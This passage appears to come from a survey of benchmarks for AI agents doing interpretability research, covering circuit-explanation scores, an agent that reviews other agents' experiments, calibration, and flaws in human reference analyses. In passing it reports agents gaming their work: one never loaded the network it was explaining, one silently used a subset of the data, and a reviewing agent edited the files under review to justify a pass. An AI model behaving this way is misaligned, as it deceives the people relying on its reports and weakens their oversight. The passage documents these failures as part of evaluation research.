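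In the running-fraction network, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured how much the first MLP's output differs between tokens. The output for x was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE concluded that the MLP marks each x. Swapping the MLP's output between x and another letter then changed the network's answer almost exactly as if the letter had changed.

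The attention head in the second layer was harder to describe correctly. One description was right that the head computes the running fraction but wrong that it attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all positions so far and averages the marks. Khan and colleagues graded this description as partly correct. Such an error can survive validation. One of the agent's plans for testing this head was to replace its output with its average and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. A loss of accuracy would show that the head is needed, but it wouldn't show which attention pattern the head uses, because the loss would be the same under either.

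Two judge models grade each description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower grade counts. Khan and colleagues compared these grades with human grades for a sample of 68 descriptions and found a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role type | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
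| Role description | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The role descriptions matter most here because role types are easier to guess. Many of the circuits are very simple, but even the best models scored just under 0.6 on descriptions.

The task score is a poor measure of interpretability, because the examples often reveal the task. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, on 31 of the circuits with the same underlying model but no fixed loop. It matched HyVE's score for describing the task, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

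### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' hypotheses mostly followed from their observations. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater gave the three stronger models an average of 1.94 out of 2 on this criterion. Qwen scored 1.41 because it tended to add details it hadn't observed.

Most of the problems came when the agents tested their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests scored only 1.24, often because they checked whether a component mattered and not whether it did what the hypothesis claimed. Gemini was in between on both. The code errors were mundane, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, or positions off by one because of the extra token at the start of the input. Better tools could prevent many of these errors, but poor experimental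 design is a more serious problem. It is also harder to measure, as human raters agreed much less on the quality of a test (kappa of 0.37) than on the quality of a description (0.83).

Removing the validation step lowered the score for role descriptions from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for GPT-5.4, whose tests often failed to run. Testing seems to help when the agent can carry it out. The one-shot comparison may have given a different result because models can use memory and guesswork in place of experiments on famous circuits, but less easily on unfamiliar ones. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models, networks and grading.

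Running HyVE on all 84 circuits cost about $34 with Gemini, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that completes sums like "A+B+C=" in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. The circuit comes from a 2025 paper that appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs. The paper didn't give a role for each component, so they wrote the reference answers themselves after running interventions on 99 sums that Llama-3-8B gets right.

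Of the ten components, five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the last position, where the model computes the answer. Setting the output of head 16.21, which carries A, to zero cuts accuracy from 100 to 19 percent. For head 15.13, which carries B, accuracy falls to 37 percent. C has a main route and two backups:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.31 (first backup) | 98% |
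| 15.3 (main route for C) | 75% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 (second backup) | 12% |

An agent that removes only 15.31 will conclude that it hardly matters. The circuit also contains two late MLPs and two late heads that look important but aren't. Under the logit lens, they seem to promote the right answer, but removing any one of them has almost no effect. Khan and colleagues kept them in to test whether the agents would be misled. The tenth component is an MLP that helps with the arithmetic without directly writing the answer.

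Three people graded each explanation, and the majority grade stood. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had done best on role descriptions in the small circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. Gemini often treated logit lens signals as proof that a component was doing something.

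The loop succeeded on head 16.1. Claude first hypothesized that the head was a main route for C. Removing the head changed nothing, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup. It then removed the head together with both of the other routes, and accuracy dropped. This kind of redundancy also complicated the human analysis of indirect object identification. However, this is only one circuit, and Claude received the list of components at the start, so it didn't have to find them among the model's thousand or so attention heads.

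### Checking the experiments instead of the conclusions

An agent can reach the published conclusion without doing the work, as the coding agent did when it never loaded the network. Bai and colleagues check the work directly with a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent. It receives the research plan, code, data and report, and applies a list of pass-or-fail checks. It reruns the code and tests whether the conclusions follow from the results. In a fresh session, without access to the report, it tries to reproduce the experiments from the plan and code. Another agent then compares the numbers, allowing a difference of 5 percent. Finally, MechEvalAgent tests the finding on a new example or a new model.

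The team applied this to the same 30 pieces of research that its experts checked. One expert went through the same list for each piece. Agents wrote 20 of the 30. Ten of those replicated known mechanisms, including modular addition and indirect object identification, and the other ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on over 80 percent of the checks. This somewhat overstates its ability, because most checks pass and an evaluator that passed everything would also agree with the experts much of the time. Its results on failures are more informative. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported 51 that they had missed. When it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average, largely because it marked too many checks as failed.

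One of the failures the expert missed was in a replication of the acronym circuit. The report gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In a project on unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent pointed out that removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, while the expert noted only that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent also missed a problem that an expert caught. A report supported a claim about multilingual tasks in general with a value of +0.13 for one neuron, but that value came from translation alone.

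The 51 extra issues probably include some false alarms. The experts gave MechEvalAgent's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, but these experts also wrote the paper, and no second expert checked their work. On the check for redundant code, MechEvalAgent agreed with people only 30 to 40 percent of the time. It could also be too lenient. In early trials, it sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access.

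This approach needs no reference answer, so it can be used on mechanisms that nobody has analyzed. But it only tests whether the evidence supports the claim, and a badly chosen experiment can produce consistent, reproducible evidence for a false claim. The first knockouts in the indirect object circuit used the wrong kind of average and would have misled the team in the same way on every rerun. Catching such an error requires either a reviewer who understands the method or a known answer that the result contradicts.

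### Results with newer models

Models have improved since these studies, and at least one benchmark tests a later generation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten agents can find the feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9B. The agents write test texts, see which features respond, and submit one feature. Experts selected the reference answers.

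The score has three equally weighted parts. Rank compares how prominent the submitted feature is with the experts' choice:

100 × 2 r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

where r is the feature's average position when all features are ordered by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept. If the experts' feature comes fifth on average and the agent's fifteenth, the score is 100 × 10/20, or 50. The other two parts measure whether the feature responds only to its concept, and whether strengthening it makes the model write about that concept.

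| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Effect on the model's writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |

The top three are too close to rank, given how much their scores varied between runs. All of the agents were much better at finding features that respond to a concept than features that influence the model. Tan and colleagues also found that agents could design good comparisons and then misread the results. Gemini made similar mistakes on the Llama circuit, where it also mistook a signal that accompanies the answer for one that produces it.

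Finding a feature is a different task from explaining a circuit. An expert's choice of feature is a strong benchmark but not a known truth, because an agent could in principle find a better one, and the rank formula allows scores above 100. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

### Confidence

None of these scores measures calibration. HyVE returns only "support" or "refute", and Haklay and colleagues' agent returns a final hypothesis, both without an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

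An agent can be well calibrated without being useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the extreme case of a system that reports its average accuracy as its confidence every time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. Take two agents that each explain 20 components and get 12 right:

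| | Stated confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% on 10 components | 7 of 10 | 20 points |
| Agent A | 60% on 10 components | 5 of 10 | 10 points |
| Agent B | 60% on all 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 |

Agent A has an error of 15 points and Agent B has none, but only Agent A's confidence helps a person decide which explanations to check first.

Studies of agents in other fields suggest that stated confidence will look more like Agent A's, or worse. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' confidence consistently exceeds their success rate. Their confidence can still help rank answers, but it isn't usable as a probability without correction. The paper attributes the overconfidence to agents' incentive to justify actions they have already committed to. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed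 a data analysis and estimated how often a repeat with slightly different choices would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the results of actual repeats (0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they didn't), and they clustered between 30 and 70 percent.

Repeating the whole analysis may work better than asking. Agreement among repeated answers was the better guide in Torrielli and colleagues' study of secret words, and Bai and colleagues suggest that a person should look more closely at checks on which MechEvalAgent's three runs disagree. However, repetition is less useful for famous circuits, because a model that remembers a wrong published claim will repeat it every time.

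Measuring calibration also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong, but HyVE's partly correct descriptions aren't. A benchmark could split each description into separate claims and ask for a confidence in each. For the running-fraction head, the claim "averages over the positions so far" would be true and "attends mainly to the x's" would be false.

### How many cases it takes

Claude's eight out of ten on the Llama circuit could come from an agent that is much better or much worse than 80 percent. A standard formula for the 95 percent interval, due to Wilson, is

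(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share correct, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this is (0.992 ± 0.314)/1.384, or 49 to 94 percent.

| Model | Fully correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The test is large enough to distinguish Claude from Gemini, but not Claude from GPT-5.4. The intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes ten independent cases. Three of the ten components carry the same number and four are similar decoys, so an agent that misunderstands one component will probably misunderstand the others in its group.

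Estimating an accuracy of around 80 percent to within five points either way takes about 250 independent cases. Measuring calibration takes that many at each level of confidence, so five levels would take well over a thousand. The six circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected have only 143 components in total, and AgenticInterpBench has only 163.

Existing benchmarks are large enough to test at least whether an agent's confident explanations are right more often than its doubtful ones. If 16 of 20 confident explanations were correct and only 8 of 20 doubtful ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. HyVE already produces a rough signal of confidence, because it leaves a component unresolved when none of its three hypotheses passes testing. Comparing the grades of resolved and unresolved components would show whether that signal predicts correctness.

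## Errors and gaps in the human analyses

A benchmark counts disagreement with a published analysis against the agent, but the analysis is sometimes wrong, or is only one of several explanations that fit the evidence.

### Labels that are too simple

The published analysis of indirect object identification in Pythia-160M lists head 2.6 as a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues had their agent study this head, the experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. The team then ran the model on 150 samples of general text, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of them.

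That is still far above the 2 percent expected from a head that chose among 50 tokens at random. The original researchers were also describing the head's behavior on one task, not on all text. Their label has some basis but is too broad. An agent that described the head as attending to the previous token in some contexts would be more accurate than the paper, but a strict grader might still mark it down.

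The entity tracking circuit in Llama-7B has a similar problem. The model reads prompts like "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D" and has to predict what one of the boxes contains. The published analysis labels a large group of heads as value fetchers, meaning that they retrieve the right object. Both the agent and the one-shot system found several heads in this group that didn't do this consistently. Haklay and colleagues conclude that a single label becomes ambiguous when a head shows a pattern on only some inputs. A better label would include how often the pattern occurs and on what kind of text.

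### Faithfulness scores that change with the test

Faithfulness scores seem more objective than labels, but they depend on details of the experiment. Researchers retested three published circuits, changing how they isolated each circuit from the rest of the model:

| Circuit | Published test | Result | Changed test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Replace other heads with averages | 87% of the logit difference | Replace other connections too | About 150% |
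| Docstring, two-layer model | Replace other heads with their output on another prompt | 58% of answers right (full model: 56%) | Replace other connections, at exact token positions | Much lower |
| Athletes' sports, Pythia-2.8B | Replace other connections with averages | Picks the correct sport | Replace them with values from another prompt | 0% of answers right |

The explanation of the indirect object circuit specifies which heads feed which others. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection among its own heads intact, including some that the explanation omits, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. Removing the omitted connections as well raised the average score from 87 percent to about 150 percent. The higher score is worse, because it means the isolated circuit gives the right name a much larger advantage than the full model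 does.

The averaging method also affects the score. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Their method gives 4/4.5, or 89 percent. But the circuit's difference is 75 percent of the full model's on one prompt and 200 percent on the other, which averages 138 percent. In the retest, few prompts scored close to 100 percent and some scored over 10,000 percent. Scores that high can occur when the full model barely prefers either name, because the circuit's difference is then divided by a number close to zero.

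Scores were also higher for sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave"), and they rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement averages. Using only about four prompts gives a score that matches the published 87 percent. The researchers suspect that such a small sample leaves traces of particular names in the average, which push the model toward wrong answers.

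In the sports example, replacement values averaged over many athletes favor no particular sport, while values from a prompt about one basketball player push the model toward basketball. The original analysis was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the whole circuit, so the zero result doesn't refute it. Removing the located part destroyed performance with either kind of replacement, as expected if the original claim is right.

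The right test depends on which components the analysis is meant to find. Replacing outputs with zeros identifies all the components that produce the behavior, including those that make GPT-2 small answer with a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts preserves the tendency to answer with a name and identifies the components that determine which name it gives. The correct circuit differs between the two cases, so a reference answer has to state which one it describes.

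This precaution is necessary even with compiled models. The original evaluation of ACDC, the connection-pruning program, used two of them. Its reference circuits contained every connection needed when the others were set to zero, but the search programs replaced each connection's value with one from another input. Some connections carried necessary information that was the same on every input, so replacing their values changed nothing and the programs left them out. Two of the three programs also searched for components rather than connections. All three recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers matched the reference circuits and the searches to each other, which showed that the programs' earlier mistakes came from the benchmark.

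### Two ways to add on a circle

A correct explanation of one network can be wrong for another that does the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a second algorithm for modular addition that looks much like the Clock that Nanda and colleagues found. Both algorithms place the two numbers a and b on a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates to add the two angles. The Pizza takes the point halfway between them:

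midpoint = cos(w(a-b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The midpoint lies in the direction w(a+b)/2, half the angle the network needs, or in exactly the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives w(a+b) in both cases, because opposite directions differ by half a turn, which doubles to a full turn. Taking a midpoint requires only addition, so a head that attends equally to both numbers can do it, and the MLP can approximate the doubling. Networks whose attention is fixed to be uniform learn the Pizza. At each frequency, the score for a candidate answer c is then

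|cos(w(a-b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b-c))

The Clock's score has the same formula without the first factor. This factor distinguishes the two algorithms even when both always give the right answer. Modulo 113, both 50 + 70 and 60 + 60 equal 7. At frequency 14, the numbers 50 and 70 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center and the first factor is only 0.07. For 60 and 60 it is 1. A Clock network gives the answer 7 the same score at this frequency for both sums. But a Pizza network gives it a score near zero for 50 + 70 and has to make up the difference at other frequencies.

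The same factor shows that the original analysis probably identified the right algorithm. A weighted sum of plain cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in that network's logits. In an ideal Pizza network it would explain only (2/π)²/(1/2), or 81 percent, because plain cosines can't capture how the logits vary with a - b.

An agent could easily confuse the Clock and the Pizza, because in both kinds of network the embedding shows the waves that gave the first clue to the Clock. An agent that finds the waves and then recites the well-known Clock explanation would be wrong about a Pizza network. A benchmark with only the Clock as its reference would mark that answer correct, and would mark an agent wrong for identifying the Pizza.

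### Many circuits in one small network

Several explanations sometimes fit the same network. Researchers trained MLPs with two hidden layers of two to four neurons to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. These networks are small enough for a program to try every subcircuit, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep.

With two neurons in each layer, several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Some used different neurons, so none of these was just a smaller version of another. Choosing the simplest still left more than one subcircuit, because some had the same number of connections arranged differently.

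The researchers then compared the candidates on inputs outside the training task. They added noise, and they multiplied inputs, for example turning (0, 1) into (0, 10), which should still give 1. Neither test picked out one subcircuit. One candidate matched the full network's yes-or-no answers more often under noise, but its logits seemed to follow the network's less closely. When the researchers trained the network without noise, the candidates differed more, but one was more robust to noise and another did better on the multiplied inputs.

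All these tests compare only inputs and outputs, so interventions inside the network might still distinguish the candidates. More than one candidate may also be real, if the network computes its answer in several ways in parallel. But Sun and Toneva cite a more general result by Méloux and colleagues from 2025, that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Language models also have too many possible circuits to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone allow 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. People who publish a single circuit have usually compared it with only a few alternatives.

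### The car in the dog neurons

A doubtful explanation of one of the best-known circuits in an image model influenced how researchers thought about neural networks for years. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They found a feature that detects cars and seemed to spread, in the next layer, into neurons that detect dogs. They took this as evidence of superposition, with the network storing "car" as a pattern across unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. The example appeared in their 2020 article *Zoom In*.

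Cammarata withdrew this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026), mainly because "nothing reads that combination". If the dog neurons were storing the car, a later neuron should reassemble it from their joint activity, and he says none does. He also says this is the only circuit of its kind he has seen, and he knows of no other published example. He now attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition.

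According to a Chinese news report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), Cammarata's team used agents to trace and ablate the circuit and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The signal then splits into one circuit that recognizes cars and another that recognizes dogs.

The original mistake apparently came from the program researchers used to see what a neuron detects, which generates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contain many more dogs than cars, so the program tended to produce images of dogs even for a neuron with a broader role. The same report describes a similar correction for a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's team thinks this neuron detects V shapes, since fox faces and jets of flame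 also activate it and round objects suppress it.

The old and new interpretations of the car circuit include the same neurons but give them different roles. A benchmark based on *Zoom In* that tests whether an agent can find the circuit's neurons would not need to change, but one that tests whether it can identify their roles would have penalized it for giving Cammarata's current interpretation.

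That answer could also be wrong. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the criticism reported in the press concerns its general claims, not this circuit. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition analysis, finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

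The evidence on whether InceptionV1 uses superposition elsewhere is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found that at least some neurons that had looked uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. Cammarata's team, however, shrank a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, unrelated features should have ended up sharing neurons. Instead, according to 高's report, each of the 10 neurons covered a broader but coherent category, such as curves at many angles. Neither result shows what the dog neurons do. A more direct test would be to show them dogs from the side and other symmetrical objects from the front.

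### What faulty references do to scores

Nobody seems to have measured what share of published role labels is right. Suppose a benchmark has 100 components, each with one published label, and 85 of those labels are right. An agent that identifies every role correctly would score 85, while one that copies the published labels would score 100.

Agents between these extremes can also end up in the wrong order. Let r be the share of reference labels that are right and a the share of the agent's explanations that are right. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference, its expected score is

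score = r × a + (1 - r) × (1 - a) × m

where m is the chance that the agent and the reference, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time scores about 77 percent if m is zero. An agent whose mistakes overlap with the reference's does much better:

| Agent | Explanations that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 85 |
| Makes 10 unrelated mistakes | 90 | About 77 |
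| Repeats 12 of the reference's 15 mistakes | 88 | 97 |
| Copies the reference | 85 | 100 |

An agent that doesn't remember the paper could still repeat its mistakes by using the same misleading tool, such as the old method of generating images for the dog neurons.

Adding cases doesn't fix this, because a benchmark with 10,000 components and the same error rate would measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Faulty references also distort measured calibration. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time and states 95 percent confidence would match the reference only about 81 percent of the time, so it would look overconfident by 14 percentage points.

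### Correcting the reference

One remedy is to treat labels as provisional and recheck them when an agent disagrees. Rechecking the 15 disagreements of the agent in the table's first row would show that all of them are errors in the reference. But the agent that copies the reference never disagrees with it, and the one that repeats 12 mistakes would expose only the other three. Researchers therefore also need to recheck a random sample of components on which the agent and the reference agree.

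Rechecking should rely on an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, not on which explanation sounds better. Running the model on 150 texts was enough to cast doubt on the label for head 2.6. For modular addition, comparing the logits for 50 + 70 and 60 + 60 at a single frequency would help distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. The benchmark also needs version numbers, because an agent's score can change when a label does.

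Another remedy is to accept several answers when no available experiment can tell them apart. A benchmark for modular addition could list both algorithms, but if experiments can show which one the tested network uses, it should accept only that one. Similarly, if three subcircuits pass every test, an agent should get full credit for any of them, and extra credit for reporting that the evidence doesn't distinguish them.

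Two correct explanations can also use different words. Sun and Toneva have developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without describing it. They make altered versions of each network by changing only components that don't affect its behavior on the task. Then they check whether the network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own altered version or to that of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two results should be about equally common. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the results split evenly and 0 when each network always resembles its own altered version more.

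On Sun and Toneva's six hand-written programs for checking a list of numbers, congruity was high between networks built from the same program. Congruity averaged 0.43 among different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflects how similar two algorithms are. On indirect object identification, earlier human analyses had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

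A benchmark could use this test by building a network from the agent's explanation and comparing it with the network the agent studied, which would avoid judging the explanation's wording. But this works only for explanations precise enough to turn into a program, and a published label like "value fetcher" is too vague for that.

### Swapping components

The label-free measure that Haklay and colleagues propose assumes that exchanging the weights of two attention heads with the same job should hardly affect the model's output. The team makes two separate exchanges for each pair of heads. One swaps the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends. The other swaps the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes to the residual stream. The distance between heads h1 and h2 is

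dist(h1, h2) = ½ ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap. It is a symmetric version of the KL divergence and is zero when the predictions don't change. The team averaged it over 40 prompts for each task.

These distances can then grade any grouping of the heads. For each head, let d_own be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and d_other its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

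s = (d_other - d_own) / max(d_own, d_other)

A head at an average distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.3 from the nearest other one scores (0.3 - 0.2)/0.3, or 0.33. If the distances were the other way around, it would score -0.33. The grouping's score is the average over all heads:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
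|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | -0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 | -0.09 | -0.08 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that they reflect something real about the models. In GPT-2 small, for example, name mover 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to heads with other roles. But the published groups never score above 0.21 out of a possible 1. On the colored objects task they score almost zero, so heads with the same published role are barely more interchangeable than heads with different ones.

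Haklay and colleagues also checked whether groupings with better silhouette scores agreed more with the published groups. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.74 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other tasks, and only 0.03 for Pythia-160M, the model with the disputed head 2.6. One bad label can't explain such a low correlation. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the measure or the published grouping is wrong.

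On acronyms, the best runs of both systems scored almost twice as high as the published groups. These runs may have found a better grouping, but the best of fifteen attempts may also owe a lot to luck, since there were only eight heads and scores varied widely between runs. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among repeated runs when no reference answer exists.

The measure can't replace role labels, because it scores only how the heads are grouped. An agent could put all the name movers together, describe them as detecting verbs, and get the same score as one that described them correctly. The distances may also reflect more than a head's role. Two heads in distant layers could do the same job but read their inputs in different formats, and swapping their weights would then disrupt both. If other heads can take over the work of two heads, swapping those two might change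 little, even if their roles differ. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

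## Known mechanisms as training data and as a source of reward

Known mechanisms could be used to train agents as well as score them. In supervised learning, a model is trained on many networks paired with their explanations and learns to predict the explanation of a new one. In reinforcement learning, an agent works on a network and receives a reward when its result passes a check. Researchers have tried both, but almost always with answers that a computer can produce, because training requires far more examples than people have analyzed by hand.

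### Predicting the program from the weights

The Tracr compiler by Lindner and colleagues can mass-produce training data as well as test cases. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used it to train a model that turns compiled weights back into a RASP program.

One decompiler is a transformer trained to recover RASP programs from the weights of transformers compiled from them. The dataset began with randomly generated programs that used each operation about as often as people do. Removing those that were invalid, too long or too slow to compile left about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler takes in the weights one matrix at a time, then predicts the program piece by piece, giving each line's operation and its inputs. It is trained to match the original program, without running experiments or receiving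 a reward.

On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26 percent exactly. Another 47 percent of its outputs differed from the original but computed the same function, and 91 percent of all outputs compiled. Most of the errors were small. When it was given the correct beginning of the program before each prediction, every output had at least 68 percent of its pieces right.

Thurnherr and Riesen count any program that computes the right function as a valid decompilation, even if it differs from the original. Some differences are harmless. In one pair, one program takes the absolute value of a count and the other replaces negative values with zero, which has the same effect because counts are never negative. But the predicted program can also compute the function by different steps, and then it is wrong about the mechanism. In a sample of 10,000 random programs, about 60 percent gave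 the same outputs as at least one other program, so many test programs probably compute functions that the decompiler had already seen in training.

The method is also far from working on real language models. Besides the sparsity of compiled weights, another obstacle is the size of the decompiler, which has about a thousand times as many weights as the transformers it decompiles. At that ratio, a decompiler for GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights) would need more than 100 billion weights.

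In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile ordinarily trained transformers without example pairs. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in a version of RASP that allows graded attention. This rewrite is exact if a linear step can replace each layer normalization. The program has a variable for every path through the network, so it can be enormous. They then prune whatever has little effect on the output and replace the learned matrices with simple operations, such as "select the previous position", wherever the program still behaves like the network.

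A one-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that count the characters and output the most common one. The program for sorting is almost as simple. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the network first outputs 4, the smallest number. At each later step it attends to the numbers larger than the current one, most strongly to the closest, and outputs that number.

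Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the short program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. They expected success only for networks that had learned a general algorithm. To find these, they trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets) passed this test. Decompilation succeeded for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed for the networks that did not generalize to longer inputs.

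A network may have a simple program even if the method fails to find one. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four or twelve levels deep, but failed at three levels because the linear steps could not replace that network's layer normalization. Huang and colleagues think an entire language model is unlikely to have a short program, but parts of one might.

### Rewarding faithfulness in MechRL

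Localization suits reinforcement learning because a formula can score any proposed circuit. In MechRL, Khadka trains a small neural network to prune connections from GPT-2 small. This pruning network is not a language model and writes no explanations. For each connection, it receives 16 numbers, including the layers the connection joins and an estimate of its importance. At each step, the pruning network can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut all remaining connections out of one component, or stop. Cuts are permanent, and the network has at most 150 steps.

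GPT-2 small has too many connections for the program to handle, so a gradient-based method first selects the 3,000 that seem most important. The value of a circuit is then

Φ = w(1 - k/K) - λ max(0, τ - f)

where k is the number of connections left, K is 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target, which is the faithfulness of all 3,000 connections together. Khadka sets w to 1 and λ to 5. The reward for each step is the change in Φ.

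Suppose the target is 0.95, and the program has 1,000 connections left with a faithfulness of 0.95. Φ is 1 - 1,000/3,000, or 0.667. The program then cuts 30 connections. If faithfulness does not change, Φ rises to 0.677 and the reward is 0.01. If faithfulness falls to 0.94, the penalty is 5 × 0.01, so Φ falls to 0.627 and the reward is -0.04. Below the target, losing one percentage point of faithfulness lowers Φ by as much as 150 cuts raise it.

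The behaviors to train on came from the human analyses, as did the lists of components used to check the results after training. This formula does not refer to any published circuit.

Khadka trained the program on twelve behaviors, which are four variants each of indirect object identification, greater-than and docstring completion. Within each family, only the wording of the prompts changes, so the program trained on three mechanisms. Khadka then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviors. A short round of extra training on each new behavior made the circuits smaller:

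| New behavior | Connections kept, frozen program | Connections kept, after extra training | Published components in the frozen program's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
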